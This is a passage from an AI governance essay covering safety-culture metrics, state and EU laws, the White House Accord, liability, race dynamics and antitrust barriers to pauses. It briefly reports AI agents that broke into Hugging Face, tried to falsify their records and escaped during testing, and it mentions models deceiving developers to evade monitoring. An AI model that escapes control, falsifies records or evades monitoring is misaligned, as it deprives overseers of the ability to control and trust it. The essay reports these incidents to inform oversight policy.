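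It would be hard to show that these scores predict conduct. With only twelve companies, the correlation between score and incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. In other industries, a work group's safety climate correlated with its accidents at only about 0.39, even though the workers themselves rated the climate. The comparison would also make honest companies look worse, since a company that searches its records and discloses what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

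The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded companies using 33 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. In both 2025 editions, the highest overall grade was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI safe. The index covers more than written policies, but much of its evidence comes from what companies publish or choose to tell the institute.

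Car safety offers a better model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Manufacturers take part even though testing is voluntary, and Euro NCAP crashes their cars instead of grading their safety policies. An AI equivalent would be an unannounced drill, in which outsiders trigger a realistic alarm at each company and publish how long staff take to stop the run. In OpenAI's real emergency in September, this took about two and a half hours.

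### A sound measure of safety culture

No single number can capture a company's culture, but several measures with different weaknesses would be hard to manipulate all at once.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | Whether people expect support when they raise a concern | Staff may fear that managers can identify them, or may want to protect the company |
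| Near misses reported | Whether people notice problems and trust the reporting system | More reports could mean more trust or more danger |
| Unannounced drills | Whether people use their authority to stop work | Staff may recognise a drill, or act differently when a launch is at stake |
| Safety objections that changed a decision | Whether concerns carry weight when they cost money | Managers may accept cheap objections and reject expensive ones |

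The survey needs careful design. In its May review, METR found that a survey Anthropic had cited as evidence revealed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. That survey covered how staff used AI, but the same faults would ruin a survey of safety culture. Questions about events are probably more reliable than questions about attitudes, because it is harder to give a stock answer to "Did you see anything unsafe in the past three months, and did you report it?" than to "Does your team value safety?" An outside group should run the survey, publish the wording and response rate, and never report results for teams so small that managers could guess who said what.

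Planting harmless faults would make the number of reported near misses easier to interpret. Suppose an evaluator plants twenty minor faults in test environments, with the agreement of senior managers, and staff report twelve. If staff report real problems at the same 60% rate, then thirty genuine reports imply about fifty near misses. With only twenty planted faults, the true number could easily be anywhere from about forty to eighty. But if the company repeated the exercise every quarter, it could tell whether a rise in reports came from more danger or from better reporting. Real faults are probably harder to spot than planted ones, which would make the estimate too low.

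To count the objections that changed a decision, an evaluator needs a record of every objection, including those that managers rejected. The evaluator should then sort them by how much each would have disrupted the company's plans. If managers accepted thirty of the forty safety objections that staff raised in a year, the acceptance rate would be high even if all thirty asked for small changes and each of the ten rejected objections would have delayed a release. The evaluator should also ask staff about objections they decided not to raise, because a company where nobody bothers to object to a launch would have no rejected objections to count.

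## How governments build competence and habits of oversight

Evaluators and auditors can tell a company that it is taking too much risk, but only a government can make it stop. Although no government knows how to align a very capable model, governments can still do useful work, much as a health inspector can close a dirty kitchen without knowing how to cook.

A government can start by requiring AI companies to provide information, such as incident reports. In the first year, officials can learn from these reports what is going wrong and where. After five years of reports in one format, they could also see whether failures were becoming rarer and which rules had helped. The government also needs its own technical staff who can understand the reports. Within months, these staff can test models and ask companies better questions. Later, they could judge whether a company is being honest in its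 safety case for training a far more capable model.

Governments need to rehearse for AI emergencies. If a company reports that its model has copied itself to rented servers in three countries, the officials on duty need to know who can order a data centre to switch off its machines, and under what law. An afternoon's exercise might reveal that nobody knows. Regular exercises would make the response routine, provided somebody fixes the problems they reveal. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. The government had completed only eight of them when Covid-19 arrived.

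A government should also obtain the legal power to halt a dangerous activity before it needs that power. The NRC could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because Congress had given it the authority long before anyone found staff asleep there. A similar law for AI would give companies a reason to prepare now for a shutdown order. In an emergency, officials would not have to argue about their authority while the model was still running.

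### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

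These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company can still drop a promise, but only publicly. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This is especially useful because the serious incidents of 2026 happened before release.

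A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, but some had tried to falsify their records, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

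Officials would learn more if companies had to report near misses. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which should make companies less reluctant to send them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, and another department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. This routine work gives officials practice before a disaster happens.

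New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's maximum.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The extra year gives auditors badly needed time to hire and train people.

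The European Union can impose much larger penalties than California. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, while California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that company's revenue.

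The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives detail that the AI Act lacks on how companies should manage the gravest risks. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Under one measure, signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The suggested signs of this include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, people who feel free to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. This is close to INSAG's approach of looking for visible evidence of attitudes. The measure gives European officials a reason to ask whether anyone uses a company's reporting channel, as well as whether the channel exists.

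The code also asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that relying only on the definition's wording could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty, and that the law's aims should guide how people read it.

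On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the testing during which the agents escaped. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only after that stage.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied mainly on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor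 or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure that problems get fixed.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
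| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines are close enough to make companies act. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for completing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The companies also set their own minimum standards and have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

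The Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, also began as self-regulation, but a federal regulator could shut down the plants INPO criticised. No regulator with comparable power backs the Accord yet, though its text acknowledges that laws may eventually follow.

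The government could strengthen auditing without a new law from Congress. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. If federal agencies bought only from companies with a completed audit, a company that missed its deadline would lose federal sales. The paper also proposes that the government approve the standards auditors use, so that companies could not satisfy the requirement with a superficial check.

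### Amodei's proposals, and who should write the rules

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing that went beyond Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay proposes five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, sets out what they would require:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
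- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require companies to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** The wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve its successors would become compulsory.
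- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would stop models from passing capability thresholds until their safety and security matched. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

The power to block training is the most important item because it would let a government act at the stage where escapes have happened. Parekh describes it as close to a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day, but didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

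Amodei has also become more willing to let states make their own rules. In June, he wanted federal law to replace state law within the safety functions it covered. By November, he wanted it mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would allow at most a very narrow federal override. Giving states this freedom seems right while nobody knows which rules work best. A weak federal law that replaced state laws would end the reporting that officials are just beginning to learn from.

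Karpf doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself. In a response to Amodei's September essay, he argues that Amodei consistently favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively. He thinks outside monitoring without government force behind it would resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, a profitable client that the firm failed to restrain.

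The November proposals answer part of this criticism. An agency that could stop Anthropic's training runs would be a real constraint on the company, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. But Karpf is right that a company will tend to suggest rules it can live with. For example, if Anthropic has the most staff to write risk reports, a law requiring long reports will hurt its competitors more than it hurts Anthropic.

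Legislators need to hear from AI companies, which know the most about how frontier models behave. Legislators can ask every developer for evidence, publish the answers, and have people with no stake in the industry draft the rules. This requires governments to employ experts who can tell a technical objection from a commercial one.

### Oversight and promotion in one agency

Government has a safety culture of its own, and better tests don't help if officials are afraid to report the results. A civil servant may see a worrying result and keep quiet because the minister has just announced a partnership with the AI company.

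In 1954 the United States Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging private nuclear reactors and regulating their safety. At public hearings in the early 1970s, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems that the agency had accepted. Critics increasingly believed the AEC could not enforce safety strictly without slowing the industry it was promoting. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate agency took over research and development.

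The split did not change attitudes immediately, partly because the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. After Three Mile Island, the presidential inquiry concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy remained and that the NRC had "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience". A separate regulator can also become too cautious, because it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Separation still makes the conflict visible, because two agencies have to argue in public about what one agency could settle privately.

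Britain's AI Security Institute shows how quickly a government can build expertise. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce that became the institute, reported that when he arrived in June 2023 the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical staff. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. One type of attack on safeguards against biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A minister can learn from these tests, without relying on a company's account, that safeguards were improving but could still be broken.

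The institute's independence is less secure. It depends on companies' consent for much of its access, and it is part of the department responsible for encouraging AI in the British economy. In a single announcement in February 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and reported a new agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services. There is no evidence that this softened any test result. But a scientist who found a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models would be reporting it to a department with a reason not to welcome the finding. The institute also needs safe habits of its own, because one of 2026's unauthorised intrusions occurred during British government testing.

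The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to test models for security risks, but also to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The department also promotes exports of American AI. CAISI's position looks a lot like the AEC's, except that CAISI started with no licensing power.

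CAISI would also need enough people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

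Suppose CAISI can test two models at a time and needs three weeks for each. It could test about 34 a year, enough for five companies that each release a model every two months. But if four models arrived in the same week, CAISI would need six weeks to finish the last two, and under a 30-day deadline their developers could release them before the tests were complete. An agency with just enough staff for an average month will miss deadlines in a busy one, and rival companies often release models at about the same time.

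Low pay makes it harder for governments to build this competence. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, whereas the standard US civil service scale stops at just under $200,000. Some excellent people will accept lower pay because governments can offer influence and a clear conscience. Others will leave after two years for a company they used to test, and may test it less strictly before they go. Higher pay and a waiting period before joining such a company would help, as would a director with a fixed term and the right to publish results without a minister's approval.

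### Stopping a model without a settled procedure

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could quickly stop a company from offering a model. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

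Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. In an emergency, an improvised order may still be better than none, but a company can't prepare for an order if it doesn't know what would trigger one. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shuts down a reactor, other operators can read the reasons and check their own plants.

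Secrecy makes even a justified order harder to trust. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so people could easily suspect that officials had singled out Anthropic for political reasons. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If companies believe that approval depends on political favour, they will put more effort into lobbying and less into safeguards.

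Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train on the answers. But they could still publish the procedure. For example, a law might let an agency halt a model immediately, provided it gave the company written reasons within two days. The order would lapse after fourteen days unless an independent panel renewed it. The agency could still act quickly, but it would have to explain its decisions, and other companies would learn from them what the government expected. Parekh notes that Amodei also wants a defined process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

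### What courts can add

Courts can make a company pay for harm even where no AI law applies. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case will probably depend heavily on what OpenAI's leaders knew beforehand. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

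The case could reveal what METR's investigation was not allowed to examine. A court can order a company to produce its messages and require employees to testify under oath, so the public may learn why people who saw warnings in May and June let the tests continue. If the two sides settle early, much of this may stay secret.

Liability also gives companies a reason to spend on safety, but only to avoid damages they would be able to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $200 million of expected harm, so the company should buy it. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, the safeguard saves it only $50 million, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. The worst AI disasters would cost far more than any developer could pay, and some would leave nobody to sue. Amodei therefore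 wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough alone.

Lawsuits can also damage a reporting culture. An engineer who describes a near miss in writing may be creating evidence against her employer, and its lawyers may tell her to report it by phone instead. Aviation regulators addressed a similar fear among pilots by promising them limited protection when they reported their mistakes. Legislators could likewise prevent plaintiffs from using confidential near-miss reports in court, while keeping companies fully liable for any harm they cause and anything they conceal.

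### What can work in one year, and what needs five

Governments can change some things as quickly as companies can. The judgements below draw on the lags in other industries and on how fast the British institute grew.

| Measure | Possible within one year | Likely to need about five |
|---|---|---|
| Required information | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal models | Records good enough to show which rules reduce failures |
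| Technical staff | A few dozen experts testing models before release | Officials who have inspected many companies and are used to contradicting them |
| Emergency exercises | A tested list of who can stop what | A practised response that survives changes of government |
| Power to halt | A published procedure for using existing powers | A federal law, with enough past decisions for companies to know what to expect |
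| Audits | Auditors hired under the Accord, and some limited findings | Regular audits that can detect deception, and a body that disciplines bad auditors |
| Liability | Perhaps some evidence from OpenAI's files | Court rulings that change how developers behave |

Congress could create a federal power to halt training in less than five years if it moved unusually fast. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. But the bill would need either the signature of a president who says AI companies should police themselves or enough votes to override his veto. A serious accident could quickly create that support, so legislators should have a carefully drafted bill ready. Otherwise they may write one in a week, with the companies supplying most of the technical advice.

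If control may last only two years, governments should concentrate on the middle column. The easiest first step is an exercise in which officials, developers and cloud companies try to stop a runaway model using only the powers and contacts they have today. It would take a few weeks to arrange and would show legislators which powers they need to create.

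## Competition between companies and countries

A legislator who proposes a power to halt AI training will hear that a rival would use the time to pull ahead. Engineers hear the same argument about much smaller decisions, such as how long to test a model. Suppose three developers each test their models for four weeks before release. One cuts this to three weeks and launches first, so the others follow. After three such rounds, each company tests for one week, though none has gained a lasting advantage or decided that one week is enough.

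Competition doesn't always have this effect. Airlines compete fiercely for passengers but share safety reports, partly because a crash frightens everyone's customers. The nuclear utilities that founded INPO were under less competitive pressure, because most of them had regional monopolies in 1979 and a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a neighbour. A serious AI accident would also hurt the whole industry, but customers can switch to another company's model in an afternoon. Many people in AI also believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain far more than market share.

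### A race that both sides might prefer to stop

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other side does. Both therefore rush, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be different, because a country that wins it could still be destroyed by what it builds.

Carlsmith imagines two countries, yours and a rival. The chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. He does not say how much you value each kind of survival, so the table below uses invented values: 1 for a world your country leads, 0.5 for one your rival leads, 0.75 for something in between, and 0 for extinction. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

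| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Average of 0.5 and 0.2 = 0.35 |

You do better by rushing if your rival rushes (0.35 against 0.2) and by holding back if your rival holds back (0.675 against 0.5), even without a treaty or threat of punishment. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doubts the others will leave to chase a hare.

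The outcome therefore depends on how much each side trusts the other to hold back. With these values, holding back is the better choice if you think your rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. If you value a world led by your rival at 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Below about 0.11, rushing is better whatever your rival does, and the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who describe a rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction therefore make the race harder to stop, whether or not they are right.

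The result also fails if a leader doesn't believe in the danger. A leader who puts the risk from his own project at 5% expects a payoff of 0.95 from rushing alone, more than the 0.75 that mutual restraint would offer even with no risk. Carlsmith points out that someone who thinks the risk is imaginary might not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Trust is also harder with more players. If each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 66%.

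The game can also favor cooperation more than a stag hunt does. If two rushed projects together raised the risk of extinction to 80%, rushing against a rival who rushes would be worth only 0.15, and each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the example can't show that countries will cooperate, only that they shouldn't assume cooperation is impossible. A country that expects its rival to rush will rush too, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

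### Holding back alone

A company that is six months ahead can spend those months on safety and still launch first. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The company can do this without anyone else's agreement and without giving anyone new power over the industry. But the extra time lasts only as long as the lead, and a company may race harder now to build a lead that it plans to use for safety later.

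A company could also drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but the remaining developers would carry on. In an essay quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It added that it would probably slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, which in the stag hunt would be an offer to cooperate if the others do.

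### Holding back together

Companies can agree on common standards, a government can impose rules on all of them, or countries can sign a treaty. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about domestic regulation. Under such regulation, a company would submit its safety case to a neutral agency, which would keep the company's secrets and decide whether work could continue. The agency would not own any AI, just as the FAA certifies aircraft without building them, so companies could keep competing and no single organisation would control the technology.

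This is much harder between countries. To judge whether an American model is safe, international inspectors might need to know how it works. American officials would assume that anything a Chinese inspector learned would soon reach Chinese developers, and Chinese officials would fear the same of American inspectors. The countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leader would lose its lead. They could merge their work into one international project, or one country could enforce the limits through overwhelming military power. Either would give very few people great power, one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint. An unrestrained race could also end with one company or government dominating the rest, so he suggests limiting the danger by dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

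Inspectors could check computing power more easily than work on algorithms. Advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, and large data centres are hard to hide, but a small team can improve algorithms in secret. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, the project with a tenth would catch up in about thirteen months. Progress might instead slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

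Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce limits for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades. A few years would be enough to get reporting systems and stop rules working, and might be enough for some of the slower changes in what engineers do without being told.

Restraint could also let authoritarian states catch up and use AI to entrench their power, if democracies regulate their own companies and authoritarian governments do not. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. In theory, a freeze that left everyone in their current position would avoid the trade-off, but in practice the country that is behind has more to gain from cheating.

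### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that competition can improve safety. In what he calls a race to the top, Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented people. Rivals then copy whatever is winning over recruits, customers or the press. His main example is the recruits who tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, but he gives no figures, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in believing that the strategy works. Amodei also expects detailed public accounts of AI's risks to improve outside oversight.

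The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first ones within eight months of Anthropic's, and other developers followed. But governments were also pressing for frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish them, so Anthropic's example explains only part of the spread. It also explains only part of the support for embedded evaluators. The White House Accord called for outside checks less than three weeks after Anthropic committed to them, but also only two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

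Safety practices seem to spread less well when they require larger sacrifices. Publishing a framework takes little effort, whereas a promise to stop training could make a company fall behind its competitors. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026, citing competition. Recruitment can also weaken safety culture at the companies that lose people. Jan Leike, who complained about OpenAI's safety culture when he resigned, now works at Anthropic. If the people who care most about safety gather at one company, fewer remain elsewhere to object to a bad decision.

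The strategy may also speed up the race it is meant to make safer. Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz says it does so only sometimes. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still push others to improve, though less strongly. If so, the strategy gives companies only a weak reason to try to be first.

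Under the earlier model of preparation time, if Anthropic's presence at the frontier shortened useful preparation from two years to eighteen months, its influence would have to make everyone's safety work a third more effective to leave the risk unchanged. Nobody has measured either effect. A good test of Anthropic's influence would be whether rivals copy a practice that delays their products, such as its new waiting period, when no government is asking them to.

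### From an employees' statement to four chief executives

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

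The signatories asked for a way to slow or stop AI development, without saying when anyone should use it. This made the statement easier to sign. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such knowledge is valuable in itself in a stag hunt, because each hunter needs to know that the others want the stag. Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

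Two months later, their bosses went further. On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed it within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, which should reduce pressure from investors for a while.

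Companies can endorse an essay without changing what they do, and these companies had other reasons to endorse it. Berkowitz suggests that a voluntary slowdown may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, with congressional elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they govern.

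### Why the companies can't simply agree

Nine days after the endorsements, the four companies faced a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that they had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Felstead had explained the legal risk in June. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification. A joint pause closely resembles a classic example of these, an agreement between competitors to limit output.

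Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a company's model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the company stops work on it and the others hear about the failure. They pause similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves:

- **Each company decides for itself.** This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement, but nobody can rely on the others to stop.
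- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still halts another's work.
- **The companies sign a joint agreement.** This is the riskiest version. Notification, verification and penalties would make the pause credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A court might treat a possible AI catastrophe differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and triple damages.

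AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

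Competition lawyers tend to prefer something narrower than an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests.

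A broad exemption seems a bad idea, because it would let the largest developers decide together how fast everyone's products improve. A letter would be safer but would offer limited protection, since state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds. Companies obeying it would not be conspiring, and it would also bind any company that had refused to join an agreement. He considers such a law unlikely soon, so guidance on joint testing and pauses triggered by an independent auditor would be worth having in the meantime.

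### OpenAI's proposal for shared checks

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for common limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposed cap on AI's abilities would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This argument goes further than most company policies, which treat alignment as the condition for going ahead.

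To apply shared thresholds, companies need to measure capability in the same way. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and has published how its own scores changed over time. A perplexity of eight means that the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to fake on text the model has never seen, but companies would have to use the same text and count words in the same way. It could also miss important gains. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so companies would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

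In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the present draft, though too harsh on the principle. A cap that rises with confidence in safety limits nothing until someone specifies the cap, the evidence needed to raise it, and who judges that evidence. If developers judge the evidence themselves, each will be under pressure to find it sufficient around the time its next model is ready.

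### China and the size of the lead

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without such qualms catch up. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and wrote that pacing within democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian regimes. He thinks that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and endanger national security.

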